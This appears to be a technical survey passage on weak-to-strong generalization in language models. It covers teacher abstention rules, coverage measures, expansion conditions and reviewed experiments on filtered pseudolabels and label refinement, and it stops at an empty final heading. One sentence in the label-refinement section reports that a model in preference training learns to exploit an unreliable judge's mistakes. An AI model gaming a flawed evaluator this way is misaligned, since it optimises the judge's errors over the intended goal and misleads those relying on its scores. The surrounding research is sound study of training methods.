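Researchers use "coverage" in two senses. In weak-to-strong theory, it is the share of prompts to which the teacher gives a pseudolabel. In work on sampling and reinforcement learning, it is the probability that a model gives to correct outputs. Neither implies the other. For example, a teacher can label every prompt even if the student cannot answer any of them correctly.

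### When a language model abstains

Unlike the two-word rule, a language model nearly always produces an output. Lang and colleagues treat its low-confidence answers as abstentions but do not specify how to measure confidence, so we have to add an abstention rule. If the rule uses random samples, we should draw them once per prompt and reuse the resulting decision, so that the teacher stays deterministic.

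The simplest rule is to let the model decline to answer, but models decline too rarely. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 38.6%. If its confidence matched its accuracy, prompts it answers correctly 40% of the time would still count as covered. In a region of such prompts, the teacher's error rate α would be 0.6, above the theorems' limit of 1/2.

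We can instead set a threshold ourselves and apply it to the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Averaging stops long answers from looking uncertain just because they are long. However, a model that puts most of its probability on the correct answer, but spreads it over many wordings, also gives each wording a low probability.

Agreement among samples avoids this problem because it compares answers rather than wording. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) filters a teacher's labels by their consistency across repeated queries. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* samples ten solutions per mathematics question and keeps the question if the most common final answer appears often enough. For free text, a sameness relation is needed to determine which samples agree. Filtering by agreement does not remove systematic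 errors, since a wrong answer that the teacher repeats in all ten samples passes the filter.

The same paper discards responses that contain no valid answer. Treating these as abstentions lowers α without making the teacher more accurate. With 700 right answers, 250 wrong ones and 50 responses that a program cannot read, α is 0.30 if the unreadable responses count as errors and 0.26 if they count as abstentions.

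A fourth option is to train a predictor of the teacher's mistakes. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) built a small network that uses the teacher's internal state at the last token of its answer to predict whether a pseudolabel is correct. They trained it on questions with known answers in one dataset, applied it to another, and compared it with other ways of choosing the same number of pseudolabels. The table gives the student's accuracy for two of their teacher-student pairs.

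| Pseudolabels chosen by | OLMo2-13B, multiple-choice questions | Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 73.8% | 10.9% |
| Random choice | 74.7% | 19.6% |
| Teacher's log-probability | 75.1% | 20.7% |
| Teacher's stated confidence | none given | 18.7% |
| Agreement between two teachers | 76.7% | none given |
| Trained predictor | 80.9% | 22.0% |
| True labels instead of pseudolabels | 81.2% | 22.9% |

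The first column shows the predictor at its best. For a Qwen3-8B student on the same multiple-choice questions, random choice gave 83.8% and the predictor 84.9%. Error rates after filtering also differ greatly between tasks. With Qwen teachers, 98% of the retained labels were right for multiple-choice questions but only 69% for a set of hard mathematics problems, so α was still 0.31 for the mathematics problems. The predictors became less reliable when moved to a different kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

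### Predicting what the student already knows

We could also ask whether the student needs the teacher's label at all. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train the student to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question, which they write P(IK), for "I know". The method has three steps:

1. The student answers questions from ARC, a set of science questions with known answers. Each question gets the label "know" or "don't know" according to whether the student was right, and the student learns to predict this label.
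2. For new questions with P(IK) above 0.8, the student's own answer becomes the training label.
3. For the rest, the training label is 0.9 times the teacher's label plus 0.1 times a weighted average of the labels of questions in the same batch. Questions with similar embeddings get more weight.

The student was Qwen-14B. Every task was a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is right.

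| Teacher and dataset | Teacher | Ordinary weak-to-strong training | Selective training | Training on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% | 83.3% | 93.4% |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% | 83.9% | 89.7% |

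Selective training performed best in all six cases, although a rival method was within 0.1 points on BoolQ with the Qwen teacher. Most of the gain came from the predictor. On CosmosQA with the Qwen teacher, accuracy fell to 81.4% without P(IK) and to 83.1% without the averaging in step 3. The averaging assumes nearby questions have the same label, which is risky here because a right and a wrong answer to one question may have very similar embeddings. The weight of 0.1 limits the effect of any errors this causes.

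These students judge answers rather than write them. The design could extend to text, since the student's own written answer can serve as a training label, but the predictor would have to work on the new task. Lang, Huang and Li measured how often the predictor scores a question the student can answer above one it cannot, where guessing would give 50%. After training on ARC, the predictor did so 89.3% of the time on SciQ but only 47.7% on the mathematics questions in GSM8K. Training on GSM8K raised the GSM8K figure to 69.3%. They describe the transfer between tasks as decent, which does not fit the mathematics result.

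### The condition for uncovered prompts under each rule

The theorem for uncovered prompts keeps the same form, so it still requires these prompts to have enough good and bad neighbours. The abstention rule determines which prompts count as uncovered, which as good and which as bad.

| Abstention rule | A prompt is uncovered if | What its good neighbours look like |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | The teacher's confidence is too low | The teacher is confident and right |
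| Agreement among samples | No answer is frequent enough | Most samples agree on the right answer |
| Unreadable answer | A program finds no answer in the response | The response contains a readable right answer |
| Predictor of the teacher's mistakes | The predictor expects a wrong answer | The predictor expects a right answer, and the answer is right |
| P(IK) | Never, because the student's own answer replaces the teacher's | Not needed |

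The third rule probably meets the condition most easily, since a badly formatted answer to one wording may be well formatted for another. The other rules depend on the question's difficulty, which tends to be similar across paraphrases. If the teacher has low confidence on all five wordings of a question, none of them has a covered neighbour. Neighbours from the same template can help, because the teacher may have high confidence on the price of 4 pens but not on the price of 4,817 pens.

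A predictor that caught every mistake would leave no bad prompts. The theorem excludes α = 0, but the first half of its argument still applies and limits a fully consistent student's error on uncovered prompts to d/c, which is 4% when d = 0.02 and c = 0.5.

With P(IK), every prompt has a label, so the bound for covered prompts applies to the mixture of the student's and teacher's answers. The rate α then includes the student's own mistakes. If the student is confidently wrong on a question and all its paraphrases, its answers introduce a systematic error into the training labels.

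### Moving the threshold

Raising a threshold usually lowers α, but it also removes prompts that could have been neighbours. Suppose a teacher answers 1,000 prompts in one region ten times each, with these results:

| Samples that agree | Prompts | Wrong majority answers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | 400 | 20 |
| 7 or 8 | 250 | 50 |
| 5 or 6 | 200 | 80 |
| Fewer than 5 | 150 | 105 |

Suppose also that c is 0.8 between good and bad prompts at every threshold, but that expansion from uncovered to covered prompts weakens as the threshold rises. The next table shows the error bounds for a student that makes no mistakes and is fully consistent, so d equals α. Any bound above zero is therefore slack in the guarantee.

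| Agreement required | Covered prompts | α | c from uncovered prompts | Bound, covered | Bound, uncovered | Bound, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.255 | none needed | 0.204 | none needed | 0.204 |
| 5 of 10 | 85% | 0.176 | 0.8 | 0.141 | 0.068 | 0.130 |
| 7 of 10 | 65% | 0.108 | 0.6 | 0.086 | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| 9 of 10 | 40% | 0.050 | 0.3 | 0.040 | 0.130 | 0.094 |

The strictest threshold gives the lowest α but not the best guarantee, because it leaves most prompts uncovered and with few covered neighbours. Which threshold is best depends on the invented values of c, so with real data we would have to estimate c separately at each threshold.

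In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, stricter filtering made the labels more accurate but lowered the average difficulty of the questions from 3.48 to 2.66. The share of counting and probability questions fell from 10.79% to 4.31%. If each topic were its own region and filtering removed all of a topic's covered questions, the theorem would give no guarantee for that topic.

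The table shows the GSM8K accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. In the second stage, the trained student labels the questions that the filter dropped, and the original strong model trains again on both sets of labels.

| Agreement required | First stage | Second stage, confident answers only | Second stage, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78.99% | 80.89% | 78.31% |
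| 60% | 80.07% | 81.50% | 78.84% |
| 70% | 80.28% | 81.19% | 80.28% |
| 80% | 80.06% | 80.74% | 79.59% |

Without any filtering, the student reached 75.20%. Filtering clearly helps, but raising the required agreement from 70% to 80% in the first stage led to only about three fewer correct answers out of 1,319, which is weak evidence that too much filtering hurts. The second stage uses coverage expansion. The student has learned to answer some uncovered questions, and its answers to them become new pseudolabels. The student still needs its own abstention rule, because adding all its answers never improved on the first stage.

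We can choose a threshold by checking some of the teacher's answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality: if n checked answers pass a fixed threshold and a share r of them are wrong, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

α ≤ r + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

If 5% of the checked answers are wrong, we need to check about 600 answers to be 95% confident that α is at most 0.10. In their test, a target of 0.10 led to a threshold that kept 16.1% of the pseudolabels, and the measured error rate stayed below the target. The inequality applies to one threshold chosen in advance, so searching over many thresholds requires a correction. We should run the same check in each region.

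### Answers that are right in part

A teacher may write a biography of a scientist that gets her birthplace right, gets her birth year wrong, and omits where she studied. A single label for the whole biography cannot record these differences. We can instead divide the prompt into questions with short answers, and treat each question as a separate prompt that the teacher either answers or leaves uncovered.

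Suppose a teacher writes 100 biographies, each of which should answer five such questions. It answers 400 of the 500 questions and gets 40 of those wrong, so prompt coverage is 80% and α is 0.10. If we instead treated each biography as a single prompt and counted it as wrong if it contained any wrong claim, α could range from 0.08 (all the mistakes in eight biographies) to 0.40 (one mistake in each of 40).

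A limit on the error rate for claims implies a weaker limit for whole texts. If the student is wrong on at most 3% of claims, at most 15% of its five-claim biographies contain a mistake, because each wrong claim appears in only one biography.

Coverage is harder to state for steps in a solution because each step depends on those before it. We can treat the problem and the earlier steps as the prompt, and the next step as the answer. As with single tokens, a student that departs from the teacher's solution soon reaches steps with no pseudolabel. A faulty step also affects everything after it, so it would be reasonable to count the later steps as uncovered, but this requires finding the first faulty step. Uzunoğlu and colleagues score only whole answers and leave scores for steps to future work.

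### The coverage coefficient

Output coverage concerns what a model could write if it had enough attempts. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, measure it with a coverage coefficient:

C = average over prompts of 1/(probability that the model gives to the target outputs).

The inverse of a model's probability of producing a target output is the average number of attempts it needs to produce one, so a lower C means better coverage. A model that produces a target output with probability 0.02 needs 50 attempts on average.

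Their target is the model's own most probable response, because they study self-improvement without outside feedback. They call this process sharpening, since it concentrates probability on outputs that the model already prefers. They prove that it cannot be cheap when coverage is poor. Take any method that learns only by sampling responses and reading their probabilities. To put more than half of the probability on the model's preferred response for all but a share ε of prompts, it needs at least about

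C × ln K/(ε² × (1 + ln(C/ε)))

samples in the worst case, up to a constant factor, where K measures the number of models under consideration. Ten times as large a C therefore requires nearly ten times as many samples. Fine-tuning on the most probable of many sampled responses comes close to this limit.

The limit does not apply to every kind of learning. Huang, Block and colleagues also analyse a reinforcement learning method that deliberately explores unusual responses and can look up the probability of any text. For some simple classes of models, the number of samples this method needs does not depend on C.

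Good coverage in this sense does not imply correctness, since the preferred response may be wrong. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses all the responses with the highest reward as the target. If a checker gives 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and every prompt has a right answer, this target is the set of right answers.

Their version of C limits how often best-of-N sampling fails. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N responses and a checker picks the best. If each response is right with probability p, all N are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most 1/(Np). Averaging over prompts gives

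failure rate ≤ C/N.

### How the definition of correctness sets the coverage

The value of C depends heavily on which outputs count as correct. If a student assigns a probability of 0.99 to each token of a 500-token solution, the probability of the whole text is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. The same student might assign a total probability of 0.6 to all texts with the right final answer, so its coverage is much better if any of those texts counts as correct.

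| What counts as correct | Probability | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| One exact solution | 0.0066 | 152 |
| Any solution with the right final answer | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Any solution with the right final answer and sound reasoning, if half of those with the right answer are sound | 0.3 | 3.3 |

For a 2,000-token text with the same probability per token, the number of attempts in the first row would be about 540 million. The other rows would not necessarily change, because a longer solution can also have more correct variants.

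This choice affected results in experiments by Huang, Block and colleagues, who sampled up to 50 responses and kept the one to which the model gave the highest probability. For one model, accuracy on GSM8K fell as the number of samples grew, because short responses have higher probabilities and leave out useful reasoning. They also added up the probabilities of all responses with the same final answer, using a majority vote to estimate the total, and this generally brought larger improvements.

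Measuring coverage by final answers can also overstate it. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that when there are few possible answers, repeated attempts will produce a right one by chance. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right one 99% of the time. In the experiments by Huang, Block and colleagues, most models gave at least one right answer in 50 attempts for most prompts. Random guessing would have achieved the same result on their yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

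### The coverage profile

Because C is an average of inverses, a few very hard prompts can dominate it. If a model is right with probability 0.5 on each of 99 prompts and one in a million on the 100th, C is about 10,000. A single prompt with no chance of a right answer makes C infinite.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a coverage profile instead. It compares the model with a reference, which is another source of outputs, such as the training data. The profile at N is the probability that an output drawn from the reference is at least N times as probable under the reference as under the model:

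Cov(N) = P(reference's probability of the output/model's probability of it ≥ N).

Lower profile values are better. Suppose the reference gives a text a probability of 0.2 and the model gives it 0.001. The ratio is 200, so the text counts as missing at N = 100 but not at N = 1,000. In the example with 100 prompts, suppose each prompt has only one correct text and the reference always writes it. The profile at N = 10 is then just 1%.

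Chen and colleagues prove that if Cov(M) is at most 1/2, best-of-N sampling with at least 2M × ln(1/ε) responses has a success rate at most Cov(M) + ε below the reference's. For example, with M = 100, Cov(M) = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, 922 responses are enough to come within 6 percentage points of the reference.

They also prove that a good profile is necessary in a weaker sense. For any model and reference, there is some definition of correctness under which best-of-N falls short of the reference by at least half of Cov(2N). The proof counts as correct only the texts that are at least 2N times as probable under the reference as under the model. The model's chance of writing one of these in a single attempt is at most 1/(2N) of the reference's, so its chance in N attempts is at most half of the reference's. Under a broader definition, the model could succeed with correct texts that the reference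 never writes.

This difference matters a lot for free text. If the reference always writes "15:00" and the student always writes "3 p.m.", the profile counts every prompt as missing. We can fix this by grouping texts with a transitive sameness relation and comparing the probabilities of the groups.

Low training loss does not ensure a good profile either. Chen and colleagues trained small models to find paths through networks and compared the profile with KL divergence from the training data. In one experiment, KL divergence kept improving during training while the profile sometimes got worse. In another, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to the length of the path, but the profile did not.

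The profile is usually impossible to measure because nobody knows the training data's probability for each text. Chen and colleagues note an exception when the reference is a teacher model whose probabilities are available, as in weak-to-strong training. But a weak teacher also produces wrong answers, so a good profile may only show that the student can reproduce them. We should restrict the comparison to the teacher's right answers, or estimate the student's probability of giving a correct answer by sampling its outputs and checking them.

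### Combining the two conditions

If a student is wrong on every prompt in a region, it has no correct answers to carry from good prompts to bad ones, however many good neighbours the bad prompts have. The theorems do not give such a student a false guarantee, because it disagrees with the teacher on every good prompt. With α = 0.2, its disagreement d is at least 0.8, while the theorem for covered prompts allows at most 0.32 when c is 0.8.

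Whether training can improve such a student depends on the method. Fine-tuning on pseudolabels gives the student correct texts for the good prompts, so it can learn outputs it would hardly ever have written. For bad or uncovered prompts, the student gets no correct texts and has to produce those itself.

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the student writes. According to *TailSFT* (2026), the initial probability of responses that earn a reward determines the learning signal before other prompts can help. If that probability is 0.01 and the student writes eight responses, there is a 92% chance that none earns a reward. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model trained on a competition problem stalled near 10% accuracy. After the model was fine-tuned on the correct derivation, reinforcement learning quickly raised its accuracy to about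 85%.

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove a version of this for simplified language models in which each prompt has one correct response. If the model starts with probability p of writing that response, the number of checks their training method needs grows in proportion to 1/p. For a model that guesses evenly among 10 options at each of 20 tokens, p is one in 10²⁰. A checker that approves or rejects each token as the model writes it replaces the factor 1/p with the number of tokens times the number of options, which is 200 here. Checking each step can therefore help a model that often gets the next step right but almost never gets the whole answer right.

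Good output coverage at the start may also disappear during training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues constructed a case with one prompt and a starting C of at most 6. Under a basic reinforcement learning method, the average reward rose steadily, but the probability of the best response became exponentially small before it recovered. The model was learning to prefer good responses that were not the best. Penalising departures from the original model did not prevent this, but repeatedly updating the comparison model to the latest version did.

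For weak-to-strong training on text, we therefore need two statements about each region. The first gives the teacher's abstention rule, the resulting α and the expansion values. The second specifies a checker and a number of attempts N that is feasible in training, and gives the share of prompts on which the student's probability of a correct output is below 1/N.

We should measure output coverage separately for good, bad and uncovered prompts. Suppose α, the fraction of covered prompts that are bad, is 0.2, and a student writes a correct output with probability 0.9 on good prompts and 0.01 on bad ones. Its average probability on covered prompts is about 0.72, which seems high, but it needs about 100 attempts per correct output on the bad prompts, where it has to correct the teacher.

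## Testing the stated conditions on trained language models

Together, the expansion and output coverage conditions predict the regions in which a student will correct its teacher. We can test that prediction by training a student, provided we fix the regions and the sameness relation before seeing its answers. Otherwise, we can nearly always find a choice that makes the prediction fit.

### The procedure

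1. Write down the checker, sameness relation, neighbourhood, carrying rule, regions and abstention rule, and audit a sample of the links.
2. Draw separate random samples of prompts for training, for measuring α and c, and for the final comparison.
3. Check the teacher's answers in the second sample and calculate α for each region. If α is 1/2 or more, the theorems make no prediction for that region.
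4. Estimate c for each region with pilot students, trained on small random parts of the training sample.
5. Check the untrained student's answers in every region, to measure its accuracy and output coverage.
6. Record which regions should show correction.
7. Train the student. On the third sample, measure its disagreement with the teacher, its non-robustness and its true error, and compare that error with the bound and with α.

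Step 2 needs separate samples because a student can memorise its pseudolabels. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt warn in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (2025) that a model is likely to repeat the mistakes in its training data when it answers the same prompts. The student would then seem to correct nothing on those prompts, even if it corrected many mistakes on new ones.

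Step 4 also allows a rough upper limit on c without pilot students. If a student in the class could be right and robust on all the good prompts, c is at most the share of bad prompts that have at least one good neighbour.

Step 6 needs a threshold for c. With the tighter formula for covered prompts, the bound for a perfect student (d = α) is below α only if

c > (1 − α)/(2 − 3α).

The threshold is 0.53 when α is 0.1, 0.57 when α is 0.2 and 0.75 when α is 0.4.

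When outputs are text, errors in the sameness relation can void the guarantee. Suppose α is 0.2 and c is 0.8, so the error bound for a perfect student is 0.10. If the relation counts two correct answers as different on 5% of prompts, the bound rises to 0.175. At about 7%, it reaches the teacher's error.

Each region also needs enough prompts. If a student corrects the teacher on 12% of 500 prompts and makes new mistakes on 7%, its error is 5 percentage points lower than the teacher's, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 points.

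### Results that would count against expansion

A true error above the bound would mean that one of the measurements was wrong, most likely the estimate of c or the checker's verdicts, because the theorem itself is proved. But it is still an open question whether expansion explains why real students improve, and other results could count against that explanation.

If regions with low c improved as much as regions with high c and a similar α, c would not predict which regions improve, and expansion would not be the reason for the improvement. Correction in a single region with low c does not contradict the condition, which is sufficient but not necessary.

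We can test this more directly by rearranging the teacher's mistakes. Take 1,000 questions with five paraphrases each, and keep only questions to which the teacher sometimes gives a right answer and sometimes a wrong one. From its answers we can then build two training sets:

- In the first, every family of paraphrases has four right pseudolabels and one wrong one.
- In the second, 800 families have five right pseudolabels, and 200 have the same wrong answer five times.

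Both sets use the same questions and have an α of 0.2. Every bad prompt has four good neighbours in the first set and none in the second. Expansion predicts that the student will correct mistakes only in the first set, so correcting as many in the second would be evidence against it.

The experiments below were not designed to test these conditions. They mostly report accuracy over whole datasets, which shows whether a student improved overall but not whether it improved where its teacher's mistakes had good neighbours.

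### Training on a weaker model's solutions

Early results on mathematics were mixed. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, fine-tuned small models on half of a training set, had them write solutions to the other half, and trained Llama 2 70B on those solutions. With Gemma 2B as the teacher, the student scored 29.0% on GSM8K, against the teacher's 25.2%. On 500 problems from MATH, the student scored 10.0% and the teacher 11.6%, a difference of eight problems.

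The GSM8K result counts as weak-to-strong generalization, but it is a poor outcome. The same student scored 56.5% without fine-tuning when its prompt included four of the teacher's solutions. Fine-tuning on all 7,000 solutions left it with about half that accuracy. Step 5 of the procedure is meant to detect such losses, which a comparison with the teacher alone would not show.

Yang, Ma and Liu got much better results by filtering. They kept only the questions on which the teacher's final answer matched the one the student gave after seeing four examples, and trained on both models' solutions. After two rounds, the student scored 56.0% on GSM8K. They then used preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response in a pair over the other. They used the student's own most frequent answer to choose which response to favour, and accuracy rose to 64.5%. On MATH, the same method lowered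 accuracy by 1.4 to 2.6 points, depending on the teacher, while a variant raised it by 1.0 to 2.2 points (5 to 11 problems).

One result gives accuracy on the easiest MATH problems, which are something like a region. Llama 2 7B solved only 7% of them, yet the student trained with its help solved over 30%. If these problems formed one region, α would be 0.93 and the theorems would not apply. Smaller regions might still have met the conditions, but the student may already have known how to solve many of these problems.

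### Worked solutions and bare answers

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* compares students trained on worked solutions with students trained on final answers alone. The table gives the results. The paper's caption for this table names DeepSeek models, but the figures for worked solutions are the same as those it reports elsewhere for Llama 3.

| Dataset and format | Teacher | Student | Same student trained on true answers |
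|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, worked solutions | 74.8% | 75.2% | 80.36% |
| GSM8K, bare answers | 14.6% | 13.64% | 30.93% |
| MATH, worked solutions | 23.8% | 27.2% | 33.2% |
| MATH, bare answers | 14.6% | 11.4% | 30.93% |

Both students did better than their teachers with worked solutions and worse with bare answers, although the gain on GSM8K was only about five questions out of 1,319. The paper's DeepSeek models provide clearer evidence that worked solutions can help. On GSM8K, the teacher scored 48.4% and the student 62.4%.

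The last row is unreliable. Two of its three figures match those for GSM8K, and no model can score 30.93% on 500 problems, because each problem is worth 0.2 percentage points. The paper also reports that the student recovered −31.8% of the gap between the teacher and a model trained on true answers, but the figures in the row give −19.6%. The GSM8K comparison has no such inconsistencies.

A condition stated only on final answers would give the same prediction for both formats in this comparison, although the working seems to matter a great deal. If the label is the final answer, "42" is the same pseudolabel whether or not two paragraphs of working precede it, and the good prompts, bad prompts and neighbours would be the same too.

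The experiment does not refute the condition, because the format was not the only thing that changed. Without showing its working, the GSM8K teacher was wrong about 85% of the time, so α was far above the limit of 1/2. The student also scored only 30.93% without working, even after training on true answers, which suggests poor output coverage rather than a lack of good neighbours.

A cleaner test would delete the working from the teacher's solutions and train a second student on only the final answers. Then α would be the same in both formats. Expansion could still differ, since it depends on what the student can learn, and a student that writes out its working may answer more prompts correctly and consistently. The condition for text should therefore specify the format of the whole response, even if the checker reads only the last line.

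### Solutions that all end in wrong answers

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, went further and trained some students only on solutions with wrong final answers. The teachers were small Qwen2.5 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. Each teacher wrote one solution to each training problem, and the students, which were larger Qwen2.5 models, trained on all the solutions, only the right ones or only the wrong ones. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, four in mathematics and one in science.

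| Student and teacher | Teacher | Student before training | All solutions | Right only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, taught by 1.5B | 30.9% | 30.7% | 45.6% | 50.8% | 43.8% |
| 14B, taught by 7B | 50.5% | 35.9% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 50.3% |
| 32B, taught by 14B | 54.7% | 38.9% | 58.7% | 59.8% | 55.9% |

Training on only wrong solutions raised every student's average by at least 13 points. According to the paper's text, this worked better for the 7B student than training on all the solutions, but the paper's own figures are 43.8% for wrong solutions and 45.6% for all solutions. Small differences mean little because one benchmark has only 40 problems, each of which moves the average by half a point.

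Expansion on final answers cannot explain the gains in the last column. Every pseudolabel in that training data is wrong, so α is 1 and there are no good prompts from which a right answer could spread. The students must have learned something other than the answers, perhaps how to write longer solutions with clearer steps. In one example from the paper, the student's response grew from 307 to 984 tokens after training, and it kept the structure of the teacher's solution while correcting the arithmetic.

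Expansion might still apply to single steps. A solution that ends in a wrong answer can contain nine sound steps and one bad one, so α could be low if each step had its own label. To test this, we would have to check each step and define neighbours for the steps.

A comparison by Yuan and colleagues also suggests that the error rate for final answers misses something important. They trained the 7B student separately on solutions from a 1.5B model that had learned to reason and from a 32B model that had not. The two teachers were about equally accurate on MATH, at 59.0% and 60.4%, but the student scored 71.2% when trained on the smaller model's solutions and 67.2% when trained on the larger model's, a difference of 20 problems out of 500.

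Training on a weak teacher's solutions does not always help. When the teacher was a 0.5B model that scored 32.2% on MATH, training on all its solutions lowered the 7B student's score from 60.2% to 52.0%. The student still scored far higher than its teacher, so this again counts as weak-to-strong generalization. Training on only the teacher's correct solutions brought the student to 69.2%, but selecting them requires the true answers.

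### Refining the labels

Ye and colleagues tested text generation on mathematics problems from GSM8K, database queries from BIRD, and a mix of ordinary instructions and requests that the model should refuse. A smaller teacher model wrote the answers used to train a larger student model. The teacher and student sizes were 2B and 7B, 7B and 70B, and 2B and 70B. The student did better than its teacher on every task but remained well below the same model trained on true answers.

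They then compared two ways to improve the student further. In both, a small model judged which of two responses was better, and its judgements were often wrong. The first was preference training. The second, iterative label refinement, changes the training data and then trains a new model from scratch:

1. Split the training prompts into two halves and train one model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it did not train on.
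3. If the new answer differs enough from the old one, ask the judge which is better.
4. Replace at most 15% of the old answers with new ones that the judge prefers, starting with those it is most confident about.
5. Train a new model on the updated data, and repeat.

Step 3 needs a rule for when two outputs count as the same. The researchers compared final numbers for GSM8K and query results for BIRD. No such check exists for instructions, so they compared embeddings and kept the half of the pairs with the largest distances.

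Refinement outperformed preference training on all three tasks. On GSM8K with the 2B teacher and 7B student, refinement gave 36.5%, 37.4%, 38.5% and 37.9% after successive rounds. Preference training started at 35.9% and fell to 34.1%. None of five variants of preference training exceeded 36.3% in any round.

Ye and colleagues suggest that preference training struggled because the judge was unreliable. A model quickly learns to exploit such a judge's mistakes unless a penalty keeps it close to where it started. But a strong penalty also prevents the large changes needed to unlearn the teacher's errors. When they replaced the judge with one that always chose the better answer, preference training improved the model.

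They also tested refinement with people, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 responses and up to a minute to compare two responses. One person explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as an unmapped forest, and another replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Refinement again did better than preference training over two rounds.

The paper argues that the data will improve as long as the judge is right more than half the time. That holds only if the new answers are at least as good as the old ones on average. Let R be the share of prompts where the new answer is right and the old one wrong, and L the share where the reverse is true. If the judge is right with probability p in both cases and there is no limit on replacements, accuracy changes by

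p × R − (1 − p) × L.

With R = 0.15, L = 0.05 and p = 0.6, accuracy rises by 7 points. If we swap R and L, accuracy falls by 3 points, even though the judge is still right 60% of the time.

The same calculation implies that accepting every new answer would raise accuracy by R − L, or 10 points, which is more than the judge achieves. In the experiments, however, replacing answers without a judge made the models worse on every task. Ye and colleagues mention model collapse, in which models deteriorate after training on unfiltered output from other models. Another possible explanation, based on expansion, is that the new mistakes cover whole families of paraphrases because the model that makes them answers similar prompts alike. In that case, c could fall even as the error rate α falls. Measuring both after each round would show whether this happens.

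### Wrong labels that the model can or cannot produce

In supervised fine-tuning, every wrong pseudolabel pulls the student towards a wrong answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* that in reinforcement learning, if none of the model's responses matches a wrong label, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that prompt. In our terms, such a label works like an abstention.

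They call these labels inactive, and call a wrong label active if the model sometimes produces it. To compare the two, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. They made inactive labels from text the model was unlikely to write, and active ones from wrong answers it gave during training. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, on which the model averaged 24.8% before training.

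| Share of wrong labels | Inactive labels | Inactive, with refinement | Active labels | Active, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

When 90% of the labels were inactive, only 80 problems still had a right label, but the model gained over 11 points. When 90% were active, it ended up worse than before training. A weak teacher's mistakes probably include both kinds, since a stronger student would make some of them itself but almost never make others. In a test of the conditions, we could measure how many mistakes are of each kind by sampling the untrained student's answers to the bad prompts.

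Yang, Zhu and colleagues also tracked the model's most frequent answer to each training problem. When half the labels were wrong, this answer at first became more accurate on both correctly and wrongly labelled problems, but accuracy on the wrongly labelled ones later fell behind. Their refinement method uses the early period by replacing a label with the model's most frequent answer if that answer has been gaining share and has also been the most frequent one in the past. With half the labels wrong and active, over 90% of the answers it selected were right.

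### Gradient coupling and neighbourhoods

To explain the early gains, Yang, Zhu and colleagues assume that training on correctly labelled prompts helps with wrongly labelled ones. The gradient for an answer gives the small change to the model's parameters that most increases that answer's probability. If the gradients for the right answers to two prompts point in similar directions, making one answer more probable also makes the other more probable. Formally, they assume that the inner product of these gradients, averaged over pairs of one correctly and one wrongly labelled prompt, is at least some positive number γ.

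They also assume that the right answer to a wrongly labelled prompt starts out more probable than the wrong label. Let G₁ and G₂ be the average strength of the training signal on correctly and wrongly labelled prompts. With enough responses per prompt, the right answers then gain on the wrong labels if

share of wrong labels < γG₁/(γG₁ + G₂).

If the two signals are equally strong and γ is 0.5, the method tolerates wrong labels on up to a third of prompts.

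This resembles expansion, since in both accounts right answers spread from good prompts to bad ones. But the coupling assumption needs no paraphrases, and because it averages over all pairs, it can hold even if some wrongly labelled prompts get no help. Expansion is stricter because it must hold for every large enough set of good prompts. Coupling can also change from one training step to the next, while the expansion theorems use a fixed neighbourhood and concern only the finished student.

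We could try to combine the two by calling prompts neighbours if their gradients in the untrained student are similar enough. This relation would be symmetric, as the theorems require. But we would need true answers to calculate the gradients, and still need a carrying rule for prompts with different answers.

The early gains are weak evidence for coupling between particular prompts, because the model may have been improving in general, for instance by learning to put its answer in the expected format. In the same study, a method that used no labels and rewarded the model for matching its own most frequent answer reached 36.9%, slightly better than ordinary training with half the labels wrong. A better test would be to remove some of the correctly labelled prompts and check which other prompts the model stops improving on.

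### Outputs as mixtures of concepts

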